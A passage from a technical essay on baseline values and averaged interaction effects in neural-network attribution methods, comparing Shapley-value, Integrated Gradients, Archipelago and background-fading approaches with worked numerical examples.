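The value of 1.17 points to another problem. If the effects in the masked image were computed with the same baseline values as the masks, every effect involving a masked square would be zero and every other effect would keep its original value. The total could not rise, so R could not exceed 1. The excess may be an approximation error, since 64 squares have 2^64 subsets, far too many to compute. Otherwise, the effects in R must use other baseline values, which would make a measure meant to judge baseline values depend on a choice of them.

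### Learning the values

In principle, Ren and colleagues want the baseline values that leave the fewest salient effects in total across many images. Counting all the effects is impossible for an image, but they found that wrong baseline values tend to break large-set effects into many small-set ones. They therefore search for values that make small-set effects weak, which is roughly sufficient.

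The training procedure shrinks the effects of small sets of variables without computing each one. It picks a variable *i*, keeps a random set of *m* other variables, and records how much the output changes when *i* joins that set. This change equals the sum of all effects that combine *i* with some or none of the *m* variables, so when *m* is small, it includes only small-set effects. The procedure adjusts the baseline values step by step to shrink these changes, for values of *m* up to 20% of the number of variables in images and 50% in tables. On CIFAR-10, each square of the grid gets one colour, so there are 192 numbers to learn. Learning them took under four hours on a single graphics card.

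On 100 made-up functions with known answers, the learned baseline values were correct about 98% of the time. The test was lenient, because the answers were all 0 or 1 and any value within 0.5 of the answer counted as correct. But the accuracy was the same whether the learning started from 0, 0.5 or 1, so the procedure wasn't just keeping starting values that happened to be right.

On a second group of functions, from earlier work by other researchers, the accuracy was 87% to 92%, but this covers only 61 of the 92 variables. Ren and colleagues left out variables that interact with nothing and variables that take part in several interactions requiring different baseline values. The second omission is more serious. In their own example of such a variable, the function contains two products, one with the factor (*a* − 0.5) and the other with the factor (*a* + 0.5). Setting *a* to 0.5 makes the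 first product zero and setting it to −0.5 makes the second zero, but no value does both. They describe the two values as equally good, though arguably neither represents the absence of *a*. In a face classifier, the pixels of a nose probably contribute to a great many combinations, so this may be the normal case.

Tests of the resulting Shapley values gave mixed results. On simple functions built from sums, differences and products, the learned baseline values gave correct results for every variable, compared with 83% of variables for zero and 73% for the mean. On a decision tree built from digits, the learned values scored 96.8%, compared with about 93% for the others. But on a slightly different tree, every choice of baseline scored between 90.8% and 90.9%.

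One of Ren and colleagues' comparisons with SHAP, a popular package for computing Shapley values, looks wrong. For a standalone term −4.23x in a function, with x = 1, they report a SHAP value of −0.010, but −2.11 when the baseline is the dataset mean. These values should match, because SHAP draws its replacement values from the data, which for such a term gives the same result as using their mean. They differ by a factor of about 200, which suggests a scaling mistake rather than a fault in SHAP's baseline values.

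### Whether fewer effects mean a more faithful account

All of this assumes that the best baseline value is the one that produces the fewest interaction effects. The black beetle is a counterexample. With a black baseline, every effect that includes the wing cases is zero, which is the fewest possible. For any single image, setting each baseline value equal to the pixel it replaces gives the shortest explanation, because it removes every effect except that of the empty set. Ren and colleagues avoid this by adding up the effects over many images, since one value can't match every image. But if the beetle were in the middle of most of the images, a black baseline for the central pixels would again produce few effects.

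Something like this may have happened in one of their own experiments. They started the learning from images with adversarial noise, and the learned values moved closer to the clean originals. On digits with a small network called LeNet, the distance from the original fell from 2.33 to 0.43. They take this as a sign that the method removes artificial effects, and they may be right, but the learned baseline then closely resembles the digit whose absence it should represent.

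Ren and colleagues answer the general objection with Occam's razor, arguing that the simplest set of effects may reflect the essence of how the network reasons. In support, they report that fewer than 100 salient effects are usually enough to approximate the network's output on all the masked versions of an input. The effects also seem to track real content, since their average strength was 5.53 in normal images and 0.23 in random noise. They also deny that a baseline value has to look reasonable to a person, because networks may not process images as people do.

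That last point is a good one, because a grey patch that looks harmless may still affect a classifier's output. The appeal to simplicity is weaker. One of Ren and colleagues' test functions contains the term 1.5·x_3·(x_4 − 1), which they acknowledge can also be written as 1.5·x_3·x_4 − 1.5·x_3. The two forms are the same function, so no experiment on its outputs can show which one is right. They choose the first because it has fewer terms, and that choice makes 1 the correct baseline value for x_4.

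Suppose the function is a credit score, where x_3 = 1 means that the applicant has missed payments and x_4 = 1 means that the applicant has a guarantor. Missed payments lower the score by 1.5 points unless there is a guarantor. The rule of fewest effects sets the baseline value of x_4 to 1, so "masking" the guarantor gives everyone a guarantor. For an applicant with missed payments and a guarantor, the term then produces no effects. With a baseline value of 0, it produces an effect of −1.5 for the missed payments and an effect of +1.5 for their combination with the guarantor. The applicant can see how much the guarantor contributed only with the baseline value of 0.

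The appearance of attribution maps is also an unreliable guide to choosing baseline values. Ren and colleagues' maps for CIFAR-10 look better with learned values than with zeros, because the high Shapley values fall mainly on the objects instead of the background. But Sturmfels and colleagues altered MNIST so that the brightness of the top left corner revealed the digit, and trained a network that relied on this corner. A simple edge detector produced a more convincing picture than the attribution method that correctly highlighted the corner.

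Deletion tests replace the highest-scoring pixels with a baseline value and measure the drop in the output. In Sturmfels and colleagues' tests, a blurred baseline did especially well when they also deleted pixels by blurring. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) proves that even for linear models, the best attribution method on such a test changes with the baseline used for deletion. In *OperatorSHAP*, where each baseline had its own reference to match, the choice of baseline made no meaningful difference to the measured faithfulness. Researchers therefore have no neutral test for finding the best baseline value, though they can rule out some bad ones, such as black for an image of a black beetle.

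### What this means for the averaging

Li and Zhang's procedure needs two kinds of baseline value, one for the masked parts and one towards which the background fades. If the background value were neutral, the images at strength 0 would be enough, and the analysis would need only 2^n runs of the network instead of K × 2^n. One could look for such a value by treating the background as an extra variable in Ren and colleagues' method. If no such value exists, as with the variable *a* above, that is a reason to try more than one background.

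But the same reason applies to the parts, for which the procedure uses a single baseline value. If the baseline for the beetle's wing cases is black, every effect that includes them is zero at every background strength, so the average is also zero.

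## Averaging over several baselines, or stating one as part of the question

With a white baseline value, masking the beetle's wing cases would change the picture, but masking anything white, such as the paper under the beetle, would not. Some researchers therefore use several baseline values and average the results. Others keep one value, state it, and interpret the explanation only as a comparison with that value.

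### Black and white together

*XRAI* (Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2019) uses just two baselines, an all-black image and an all-white one. It runs Integrated Gradients with both, then adds up the pixel scores within segments of the image to find the regions that matter most. When only the black baseline was used on a photograph of a black beetle, the high scores fell on the bright background and missed the middle of the beetle. Adding the white baseline gave scores to both dark and bright pixels.

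Integrated Gradients multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the pixel's distance from the baseline. On a scale from 0 to 1, a pixel with brightness x is x away from a black baseline and 1 − x away from a white one. The two distances always add up to 1, so Kapishnikov and colleagues conclude that every pixel gets an equal chance to contribute.

However, the formula uses the signed differences x − 0 and x − 1, which have opposite signs. Suppose a classifier's output rises by *w* for each unit of a pixel's brightness, regardless of the other pixels. The black baseline gives the pixel a score of wx, the white one gives w(x − 1), and the average is w(x − 0.5). A single mid-grey baseline would give the same result, so a mid-grey pixel gets a score of zero. In a real network, the gradients on the two paths differ, so the two scores probably won't cancel as neatly, but averaging them still doesn't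 guarantee every pixel a fair score.

Averaging over a black and a white baseline can also miss an interaction effect. If a magpie has a pure black head and a pure white belly, masking the head with black changes nothing, and neither does masking the belly with white. As with the beetle's wing cases, the joint effect of head and belly is therefore zero with both baselines, for any classifier. To measure it, a researcher would have to mask the head with white and the belly with black.

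### Drawing baselines from the data

A larger collection of baselines makes such coincidences less likely. *Expected Gradients* averages Integrated Gradients over baselines drawn from a distribution D, usually the training data. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* gives the formula, which in a slightly tidied form is

φ_i(x) = E over x′ ~ D and α ~ U(0, 1) of [ (x_i − x′_i) · ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i ]

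Here x′ is a randomly drawn baseline and α is a random position on the line from that baseline to the input. For each baseline, the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), so the expected scores add up to f(x) minus the average output over the baselines.

Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods*, argue that averaging over baselines makes any one of them less likely to dominate the explanation. They include "unbiased baseline selection" among three principles for a good attribution, and find that methods following more of the principles performed better on MNIST and ImageNet. That result covers all three principles together, so it provides little evidence about baselines alone. The argument for averaging is also modest, since the scores still depend on D.

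Kapishnikov and colleagues object that random baselines give a different map on every run, and that a pixel's weight depends on how close it happens to be to the baselines drawn. A larger sample of baselines reduces the differences between runs but takes more computation.

For interactions, averaging over baselines can also add something unwanted. In Ren and colleagues' two-variable model, with baseline values b_p and b_q, the joint effect was w(x_p − b_p)(x_q − b_q). Its average over sampled baselines is

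w(x_p − μ_p)(x_q − μ_q) + w · Cov(b_p, b_q)

where μ_p and μ_q are the average baseline values, and the covariance is positive if the two baseline values tend to be high together. The covariance term doesn't depend on the image at all. If a researcher takes the baseline values for both cheeks from the same sampled face, they will tend to be bright together or dark together, and every explained image will receive the same extra joint effect. Drawing the two values from different faces would remove it, but would produce less natural pictures.

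Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, uses sampled baselines to separate what a feature does alone from what it does in combination. The method is for tables of data, such as insurance records, and draws rows *z* at random from the training data. For each feature *i* and each row, Oh runs the model on four inputs:

- the record to explain, *x*;
- *x* with feature *i* taken from *z*;
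- *z* with feature *i* taken from *x*;
- *z* itself.

The in-context effect is the output on *x* minus the output on *x* with feature *i* replaced. It measures how much feature *i* adds among the record's own values. The standalone effect is the output on *z* with feature *i* inserted minus the output on *z*. It measures how much the feature adds among the values of a random row. The interaction effect is the in-context effect minus the standalone effect. For a single row, it equals the sum of all Harsanyi dividends that combine feature *i* with at least one other feature. Oh then averages each effect over the rows.

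In a model that predicts medical charges, the interaction effect of smoking averaged +$7,198 for smokers with a body-mass index of 30 or more and −$8,804 for those below 30. The standalone effect cannot show this difference because it is the same for every smoker, apart from sampling noise. The sign of the interaction may also change from row to row, so positive and negative values can cancel within one person's average. Oh therefore also reports the mean absolute interaction. Li and Zhang's average would benefit from the same addition, since I_α(S) may be positive at some background strengths and negative at others.

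The choice of distribution also mattered. The ranking of features changed moderately when Oh drew rows similar to the record instead of rows from the whole dataset. The correlation between the two rankings (Kendall's τ) was about 0.8 on the insurance data but only 0.47 to 0.58 on California house prices, where features such as latitude and longitude are strongly correlated. The share of the explained effect that came from interactions changed by at most 0.07. Oh treats the two kinds of sampling as answers to different questions and recommends reporting both when features are strongly correlated.

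### Two contexts or the whole range

Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, average over surroundings instead of baselines, which makes their method the closest relative of Li and Zhang's. Their framework, Archipelago, first detects which features interact and then scores the sets it has found. For a pair of features, they call everything else in the input the context. The detector measures the pair's interaction with the whole context at its original values, x*, and again with the whole context at its baseline values, x′:

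ω̄_ij = ½ [ ω_ij(x*) + ω_ij(x′) ]

Each ω is a squared difference between four outputs, all in the same context:

ω_ij = [ ( f(both) − f(only i) − f(only j) + f(neither) ) / (h_i h_j) ]²

where h_i is the distance between feature *i*'s original value and its baseline value. The expression inside the round brackets is the joint effect of the pair. The two contexts therefore resemble background strengths 1 and 0, except that Archipelago's context includes the other parts. Li and Zhang mask the eyes whenever they measure the nose-and-mouth effect, whatever the background strength. In Archipelago's original context, the eyes are visible.

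Tsang and colleagues used only two contexts to save computation. Ideally, they would average over every combination of original and masked values for the features outside the pair, but with ten features there are 256 such contexts for each pair. To justify using two, they assume that mixing original and masked features doesn't create new interactions among more than three features. Their example is the film review "bad terrible awful horrible movie", where replacing some of the words with an empty token should not give the remaining words a special joint meaning. The assumption is less safe for images, where black patches can combine into a new feature, as Ren and colleagues warned.

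Suppose the background consists of a wall and a shirt, g_1 and g_2, and a classifier computes p · q · (1 + g_1 · g_2), so that the nose and mouth count for more when both pieces are there. The mean joint effect of nose and mouth depends on which backgrounds a researcher includes:

| Backgrounds included | Mean joint effect |
|---|---|
| Both pieces masked, both original | 1.5 |
| All four combinations of masked and original pieces | 1.25 |
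| Both pieces faded together, all strengths | 1.33 |

Archipelago uses two backgrounds, one with both the wall and the shirt at full strength and one with neither. The full average adds the two backgrounds that have only the wall or only the shirt. Fading changes the strength of the wall and the shirt together, so it includes intermediate strengths that the other two methods leave out, but it never shows the wall without the shirt.

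Archipelago also squares each interaction before averaging, so opposite signs can't cancel. In a classifier that computes p · q · (2g − 1), the joint effect is −1 with the background masked and +1 with the original background. Li and Zhang's average is 0, while Archipelago's score is 1, which correctly shows that nose and mouth interact. In a classifier that computes p · q · 4g(1 − g), the joint effect is zero at both extremes and largest halfway between them, so Archipelago's score is 0 while Li and Zhang's average is 0.67. I_0(S) and I_1(S) would also be zero here, so a researcher would have to test intermediate background strengths to detect the interaction. It is unclear whether such an interaction matters, since ordinary photographs don't have partly faded backgrounds.

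In Ren and colleagues' two-variable model, dividing by h_i and h_j turns the joint effects of *w* and 6*w* into *w* for both pairs of baseline values, so the result no longer depends on the baseline. This works only if the output changes in proportion to each feature's distance from its baseline. If the model used x_p² instead, the result would again depend on the baseline value. The formula also divides zero by zero when a feature equals its baseline value, and for a nose made up of thousands of pixels, someone would first have to define a single distance.

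Archipelago does not average when it scores the sets. The score is

φ(S) = f(only S) − f(all masked)

which equals the sum of the Harsanyi dividends of S and all its non-empty subsets, always in the masked context. Tsang and colleagues separate detection from scoring because the sign of an interaction can mislead readers. "Bad" and "awful" both lower the sentiment score of a review, but the two together lower it by less than the sum of their separate effects. Their joint effect is therefore positive, although the phrase is negative. The same caution applies to any table of I(S), averaged or not.

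### What fading leaves out, and what the averages cost

Li and Zhang's fading produces many backgrounds, but they are all mixtures of the same two images, so fading is not a way of sampling baselines. The shirt pixel with a brightness of 200 and a baseline value of 120 stays between 120 and 200, however many strengths the researcher uses. If its baseline value were also 200, it would never change. Sampled baselines can make the same pixel much darker in one image and much brighter in the next.

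A bad baseline value also distorts a fade more than it distorts an average over many baselines. One strange image in a sample of a hundred baselines contributes 1% of the average. A fade mixes its single baseline value for the background into every image below full strength, with an average share of one half.

A small experiment by Kapishnikov and colleagues shows how much a score can depend on the single line along which it is computed. They built functions of two pixels that output 1 when both pixels had a brightness of 127, and random values below 0.5 at the other points of a grid. Changing either pixel slightly dropped the output below 0.5, so both were essential. Integrated Gradients still gave one of them a score of zero in some cases, because of random variation along the line far from the input. Li and Zhang average outputs rather than gradients, but unusual behaviour along their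 single line would also directly affect the result. Averaging over many lines would reduce this effect.

The two approaches also vary different things. Oh's version of the interaction effect for pairs keeps all other features at the record's own values and replaces the pair with values from many rows. Li and Zhang replace the parts with one fixed value and vary what surrounds them. Each average addresses only one of these choices, so a researcher who worries about both would need both averages.

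The number of runs grows quickly. The table assumes a face photograph with nine parts. In the last two rows, the background counts as a tenth part.

| Procedure | Runs of the network | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed background | 512 | all 512 effects |
| Average over 10 background strengths | 5,120 | all 512 effects |
| Average over 100 sampled baselines | up to 51,200 | all 512 effects |
| 10 strengths for each of 100 baselines | up to 512,000 | all 512 effects |
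| Archipelago's detector | 112 | a strength for each pair |
| Oh's method with 100 rows | about 3,100 | two effects for each part |

The figure of 100 baselines comes from Oh, who found that the random variation in the interaction effect was about 25% of the in-context effect with 10 rows, 8% with 100 and 3% with 500. Images may need more or fewer. Fading takes less computation than sampling and needs only one baseline image. It also has no random variation, because a fixed grid of strengths gives the same result every time, but it covers far fewer alternatives.

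A compromise would be to keep the nine parts and take the background from other photographs. CelebA has enough of them, and each new background would take 512 runs, the same as one more strength. The seams around the parts might affect the classifier, but its input would at least contain real walls and shirts instead of half-faded ones.

### The baseline as part of the question

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that baseline dependence is usually not a fault, although all these methods try to reduce it. The survey's example is a model that multiplies two features, x_1 · x_2, at the input (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives each feature a score of ½. With the baseline (1, 0), it gives x_1 a score of 0 and x_2 a score of 1. Both explanations are correct, because the first explains the change from having neither feature and the second explains the change from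 already having x_1. Averaging the scores gives 0.25 for x_1 and 0.75 for x_2, which explains neither change.

On this view, baseline dependence is a problem only if researchers don't state their baseline or if they present one explanation as the only correct one. Otherwise, it "is the correct behaviour". By the same principle, according to the survey, a disagreement between two explanations of the same output is informative about the model only if both use the same definition of absence, baseline, and path or perturbations. This matters for comparing Li and Zhang's results with those of Chen and colleagues, who kept the background unchanged. If the two procedures gave different effects for the same face, the difference might come entirely from the backgrounds.

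The argument is convincing when the baseline has a plain meaning. A credit applicant, for example, can understand a comparison with having no guarantor. It's less clear why anyone would compare a nose with a patch of average colour, and reporting that the baseline is black would not make the black beetle's zeros more useful. The survey calls zero "almost always wrong" for images and lists an expected baseline as a remedy for baseline sensitivity, so it doesn't treat all baselines as equally good. Stating the baseline lets others check an explanation, but the researcher still has to choose a useful comparison.

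*The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli, 2026) includes the baseline in its definition of the masked model. In one example, it splits the output of the model x_1 + x_1 · x_2² into a "pure individual effect" of x_1 and an interaction, x_1 · x_2², each equal to 1 at the input (1, 1). Even the "pure" effect depends on the baseline values, which this split assumes are zero. If the baseline value of x_2 were 1, the individual effect of x_1 would be 2 and the interaction would be 0.

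Their method also offers a way to study the background without averaging over it. They use the Shapley value again to measure how much each other feature contributes to one feature's score. In the toy classifier p · q · (1 + g²), with the background as a third part and zero as the baseline, the nose has a Shapley value of 0.83. Of this, 0.67 comes from the presence of the mouth and 0.17 from the presence of the background (figures rounded). Li and Zhang's average of 1.33 also includes a contribution from the background, but doesn't show it separately. For nine parts and a background, this calculation needs 1,024 runs, a fifth as many as averaging over ten strengths.

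### What to report with an averaged effect

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* ends with a checklist of ten items, which it offers as a proposal and not as an agreed standard. A study should state:

1. the model and the output it explains;
2. the features, their grouping and any changes made for display;
3. the baseline or the distribution of baselines;
4. the definition of a feature's absence;
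5. the path or sampling design;
6. the axioms that the method satisfies;
7. the size of the approximation and any random variation;
8. the result of a sanity check, such as repeating the analysis on a network with random weights;
9. a measure of faithfulness and one of stability;
10. the known weaknesses that apply.

This can be brief. The survey's example for an image classifier takes one paragraph, which includes a blurred baseline with a width of 30 pixels, 200 steps along the path, and an error below 1% compared with 2,000 steps.

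The checklist is for scores of single features. Averaged interaction effects involve more choices, and a report could cover the additional ones like this:

| Item | Example for a face photograph |
|---|---|
| Output | Log-odds of the correct class |
| Foreground boundary | Nine parts with published outlines; all other pixels are background |
| Baseline value for the parts | Dataset mean of each pixel |
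| Baseline value for the background | Dataset mean of each pixel |
| Distribution of strengths | Uniform from 0 to 1 |
| Number and placement of strengths | 10 midpoints: 0.05, 0.15, …, 0.95 |
| Effects before averaging | I_0(S) and I_1(S) for every reported set |

The foreground boundary determines which pixels fade and which ones the researcher switches on and off. Let *g* in the toy classifier stand for the hair. If the researcher marks the hair as a part, the nose and mouth have a joint effect of 1, and the three parts together have an additional effect of 1. If the hair belongs to the background, the joint effect of the nose and mouth is 1.33 for the same network and photograph, and the effect of the three parts disappears from the results.

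The output needs to be stated because interactions depend on its scale. Suppose the log-odds are 0 with both parts masked, 2 with only the nose or only the mouth visible, and 4 with both visible. The joint effect on the log-odds is then 4 − 2 − 2 + 0 = 0. The corresponding probabilities are about 0.50, 0.88, 0.88 and 0.98, so the joint effect on the probability is about −0.28. A reader who doesn't know the scale can't tell whether the parts interact in the network or only through the conversion to probabilities.

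The effects before averaging are the most useful addition to what Li and Zhang report, because readers who want the effect on the original background can use I_1(S) and those who want to exclude the background can use I_0(S). With a grid of midpoints, computing both takes another 1,024 runs per photograph. If the two effects have opposite signs, any report of the average should include both.

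## What the averaged effect measures

I_0(S) and I_1(S) each measure the interaction effect of the parts in S against one background. The averaged effect Ī(S) combines many backgrounds, so it is harder to say what it measures. Li and Zhang define the average but do not work out its properties. Most follow from the definition with a little algebra, and they are easy to check on a model small enough to solve by hand.

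### An ordinary effect of an averaged output

Write v_α(T) for the network's output when the picture keeps the parts in *T* and has its background at strength α. The mean of this output over all strengths is

v̄(T) = ∫ from 0 to 1 of v_α(T) dα

To get the averaged effect, put v_α(T) into the formula for I(S) and integrate. The formula is a finite sum, so the integral can move inside it:

Ī(S) = ∫ from 0 to 1 of [ Σ over T ⊆ S of (−1)^(|S|−|T|) · v_α(T) ] dα

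= Σ over T ⊆ S of (−1)^(|S|−|T|) · v̄(T)

The last line is the definition of an interaction effect with v̄ in place of v, so the averaged effects are the ordinary interaction effects of the averaged output. One can think of v̄ as a second classifier that runs the network on every faded version of a picture and returns the mean score. Whatever is true of interaction effects in general is true of Ī(S), but as a statement about this second classifier.

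This conclusion requires only linearity, which Li and Zhang list among the properties of the Harsanyi dividend, though they don't draw the conclusion themselves. If one model's output is the sum of two other models' outputs, its effects are the sums of their effects. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's version also allows weights. With ten background strengths, one can treat the network on each background as a separate model with a weight of 1/10.

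Merrick and Taly (2019) prove the corresponding result for Shapley values in *The Explanation Game*. They replace missing features with values from a "reference" input and average over many references. The Shapley values of the averaged outputs equal the average of the Shapley values for each reference. *Woodelf++* (2026) is an even closer parallel. It applies the same alternating formula to partial dependence, which is a model's mean prediction over a dataset when some features have fixed values. The resulting effects add up to the mean prediction.

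### A model with two parts and a background

Let t₁ stand for the nose and t₂ for the mouth, each with the value 1 when present and 0 when masked. Let z stand for the background, with an original value of 1 and a baseline value of 0, so that z equals α at strength α. The classifier computes

v = 2t₁ + t₁t₂(1 + 3z) + 4z

On its own, the nose adds 2 and the original background adds 4. The mouth only matters together with the nose. Together they add a further 1 when the background is masked and a further 4 when it is original.

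| | Background masked | Background original | Averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output, both parts masked | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Output, only nose kept | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Output, only mouth kept | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Output, both parts kept | 3 | 10 | 6.5 |
| I(∅) | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| I({nose}) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| I({mouth}) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| I({nose, mouth}) | 1 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Sum of the effects | 3 | 10 | 6.5 |

Both ways of computing the averaged effect of nose and mouth give the same number. The effect at strength α is 1 + 3α, which has a mean of 2.5. Applying the formula to the four mean outputs gives 6.5 − 4 − 2 + 2 = 2.5.

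### The total is a mean output

The photograph has its original background, so the classifier's output on it is 10. The averaged effects add up to 6.5, the mean output over all background strengths. Li and Zhang write that the effects of all sets add up to v(x), the output on the actual input. This is true of the plain effects but generally not of the averaged effects, which have the same symbol. The averaged effects add up to v(x) only if the mean output equals the output at full strength, for example because the background has no influence.

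The difference can be large enough to change the apparent prediction. Suppose the log-odds fall in a straight line from 3 on the original background to −3 on the masked one. The averaged effects then add up to 0, or a probability of 50%, but the network gives the actual photograph a probability of 95%. Leaving out the empty set doesn't remove the mismatch. In the worked model, the remaining averaged effects add up to 4.5, whereas the output rises by 6 when both parts appear on the original background and by 10 when the parts and the background all appear.

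When Merrick and Taly's method averages over sampled baselines, the output for an image with all its features present is still f(x), because every feature is a variable and none is replaced with a reference value. In the fading procedure, by contrast, every image includes the background, which has its original value only at α = 1, even when all the parts are present. A grid of midpoints excludes α = 1, so the network never runs on the photograph that the effects are supposed to explain.

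Merrick and Taly describe a similar difficulty with uniform sampling. They explained a model's prediction of low income for one person, using references with values drawn uniformly from the possible range. Capital gains received a score of −0.79, and no other score exceeded 0.04 in size. But this person had no capital gains, like over 90% of the people in the data. The score arose because a uniform draw almost never gives exactly zero. Similarly, a uniform draw of α almost never gives exactly 1, the strength at which the photograph is unaltered.

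Li and Zhang's claim that a few effects account for the output relies on the total, which for the face and bird images is the mean output over faded backgrounds. Their results on whether the same sets recur across images and networks don't rely on it. A setup that leaves the surroundings unchanged avoids the issue. *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions* (2025), for instance, describes masking only ten patches from the middle of an 8 × 8 grid laid over a network's feature map. If the other 54 patches keep their original values, the effects add up to the output on the actual input. For averaged effects, the simplest fix is to report the remainder, v(x) − v̄(N), as a separate number, which is 3.5 in the worked model.

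### The background as one more variable

The remainder has a definite content, which becomes visible if the background counts as one extra part, *g*, as in the shirt-collar example. The recursive property that Li and Zhang list for interaction effects then gives

I(S ∪ {g}) = I_1(S) − I_0(S)

For nose and mouth, the joint effect with the background is 4 − 1 = 3. Now suppose, as in the worked model, that the output changes in a straight line with the background strength. Then I_α(S) does too, and its mean lies halfway between the two extremes:

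Ī(S) = I_0(S) + ½ · I(S ∪ {g})

The averaged effect is the set's own effect plus half of its joint effect with the background. The other half is not assigned to any other set.

| Variables that act together | Effect | Amount in the averages | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nose | 2 | 2 | Ī({nose}) |
| Nose and mouth | 1 | 1 | Ī({nose, mouth}) |
| Background | 4 | 2 | Ī(∅) |
| Nose, mouth and background | 3 | 1.5 | Ī({nose, mouth}) |
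| Total | 10 | 6.5 | |

The missing 3.5 consists of 2 from the background's own effect and 1.5 from its joint effect with the nose and mouth.

In the worked model, the averaged effect of nose and mouth equals their Shapley interaction index, a measure from game theory. The index of a set is its Harsanyi dividend plus a share of the dividend of every larger set that contains it. The share is ½ for sets with one extra member, ⅓ for sets with two, and so on, so the index for nose and mouth is 1 + 3/2 = 2.5. The agreement depends on the background being the only other variable. In a face with nine parts, the index would also include shares of the effects with other parts, such as the eyes and cheeks. The fading procedure excludes those effects by masking the other parts.

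The plain Shapley value divides the joint effect of 3 equally among the nose, the mouth and the background, so the nose and mouth together get 2 instead of 1.5. Averaging over a straight-line fade treats the whole foreground set as a single unit, so the set gets half of the joint effect whether it has one part or nine.

*Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* proposes that a faithful attribution should divide all of an interaction effect among the variables involved and give none of it to others. The average does not meet this standard, because half of the effect of 3 disappears. The principle is for scores of single variables, and Li and Zhang may not have intended to score the background. If so, it is hard to justify the 1.5 that remains in the score for nose and mouth, since masking the background would have removed it.

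### The response between the two extremes

The fraction one half depends on the straight line. Suppose the background instead works like a switch, so that z in the formula is 0 below some threshold strength θ and 1 from there on. A classifier might respond this way if it either detects a wall or doesn't. The joint effect of nose and mouth is then 1 below the threshold and 4 above it, and its average is

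Ī({nose, mouth}) = 1 + 3(1 − θ)

The average now includes a share of 1 − θ of the joint effect with the background.

| Response to the background | Effect, background masked | Effect, background original | Averaged effect | Sum of all averaged effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch at θ = 0.2 | 1 | 4 | 3.4 | 8.6 |
| Straight line | 1 | 4 | 2.5 | 6.5 |
| Switch at θ = 0.8 | 1 | 4 | 1.6 | 4.4 |

The three classifiers give identical outputs on every image with a fully masked or original background. The differences between 1.6, 2.5 and 3.4 come entirely from images with partly faded backgrounds.

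Lundstrom and Razaviyayn distinguish methods that use only each feature's original and baseline values from gradient methods such as Integrated Gradients, which also use the values in between. Li and Zhang's average mixes the two types, since only the background takes intermediate values.

If the background enters a smooth response as zᵐ instead of z, the average includes 1/(m + 1) of its joint effect with the parts, which is a half for m = 1, a third for m = 2 and an eleventh for m = 10. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn show that Integrated Gradients divides such a product in proportion to the exponents. For t₁t₂zᵐ, the nose and mouth together get 2/(m + 2), which is two thirds, a half and a sixth for the same values of m. Both shares shrink as m grows and the response becomes concentrated near full background strength, but Integrated Gradients gives the rest to the background, so its attributions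 still sum to the full effect.

If a response mixes several powers of z, the average effect can fall outside the range between the two extremes. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* proves that the Harsanyi dividend of a set is the sum of all terms in the model's Taylor expansion (its expansion in powers of the variables) that involve exactly the members of that set. The dividend includes the terms with z, z² and z³ in full, whereas the average includes a half, a third and a quarter of them. If 3(6z − 5z²) replaces 3z in the worked model, the effect of nose and mouth is still 1 with the background masked and 4 with the original background, but the average is 5.

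The average doesn't separate the size of the background's contribution from the strength at which it begins. A joint effect of 3 with a threshold of 0.2 adds 2.4 to the average, and so does a joint effect of 12 with a threshold of 0.8. The threshold also isn't a fixed property of the network, because a different baseline value for the background would generally move it. Sensitivity to the threshold is arguably still useful, because the average is higher when even a faint background strengthens the combination of nose and mouth.

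### Effects that cancel

In all these versions the nose and mouth raise the score together on every background. Now let the background reverse their joint effect:

v = 2t₁ + t₁t₂(4 − 8z) + 4z

The effect of nose and mouth at strength α is 4 − 8α. It is +4 with the background masked and −4 with the original background, and its average is 0. The mouth has no effect on its own, so it does not appear in the averaged output, which is 2 + 2t₁. Masking the mouth in the actual photograph triples the output from 2 to 6, but a reader of the averaged effects would conclude that the classifier does not use the mouth.

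After averaging, Li and Zhang's 5% threshold for salient effects would remove the interaction between nose and mouth, even though no set has a larger effect at either extreme before averaging. The largest averaged effect is 2, so the threshold is 0.1. It would therefore remove the interaction even if its effects didn't cancel exactly, as long as their average was between −0.1 and 0.1.

Averaging may affect the finding that most effects are close to zero. For the faces and birds, Li and Zhang counted averaged effects, so some of the sets they classed as noise may have strong effects that change sign as the background fades. Averaging can't raise the total size of the effects above its mean across strengths, because the absolute value of a mean is at most the mean of the absolute values. But it can increase the number of salient effects. If one set has a strong effect only on faint backgrounds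 and another only on strong ones, each strength has one salient effect and the average has two. The paper doesn't report the effects at individual strengths, so the direction of the bias is unclear.

Merrick and Taly found such cancellation in a model that predicts bicycle rentals. For one prediction of 210 rentals, the hour of the day received an average score of only 3, compared with 47 for temperature. But in more than 60% of the comparisons with single references, the hour had the largest absolute score of any feature. With 100 references, the 95% confidence interval for the hour's average was −36 to 15. Using the full test set narrowed the interval to 0.0 to 5.1, but the average still didn't show that the hour was often the most influential feature.

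Grouping the references was more informative than averaging over all of them. In the income model, education had an average score of −0.01. When Merrick and Taly sorted the references into five groups, each containing references with similar scores, the group averages for education ranged from −0.47 to +0.08. Background strengths are easier to group because each is a single number between 0 and 1, so a researcher can divide that range wherever an effect changes sign.

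Sign changes are also a concern for real photographs. *Seeing Through Distractions* (2026) describes a test for them on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The test takes regions that most annotators judged not to belong to the main object and checks whether each region's effect on the class score reverses sign when different selections of other patches are visible. The study uses this test to select its examples, so they don't show how common reversals are. The test varies which patches are visible, so a smooth fade might produce fewer or more reversals.

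In the phrase "not very bad", Tsang and colleagues score "very bad" with "not" masked, because "not" interacts with the other two words. They suggest moving "not" gradually towards an empty word, and argue that its influence fades as it gets closer. An average over that path would combine the meaning of "very bad" with that of "not very bad". The score at strength 0 better shows what the two words contribute by themselves.

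### The curve over background strengths

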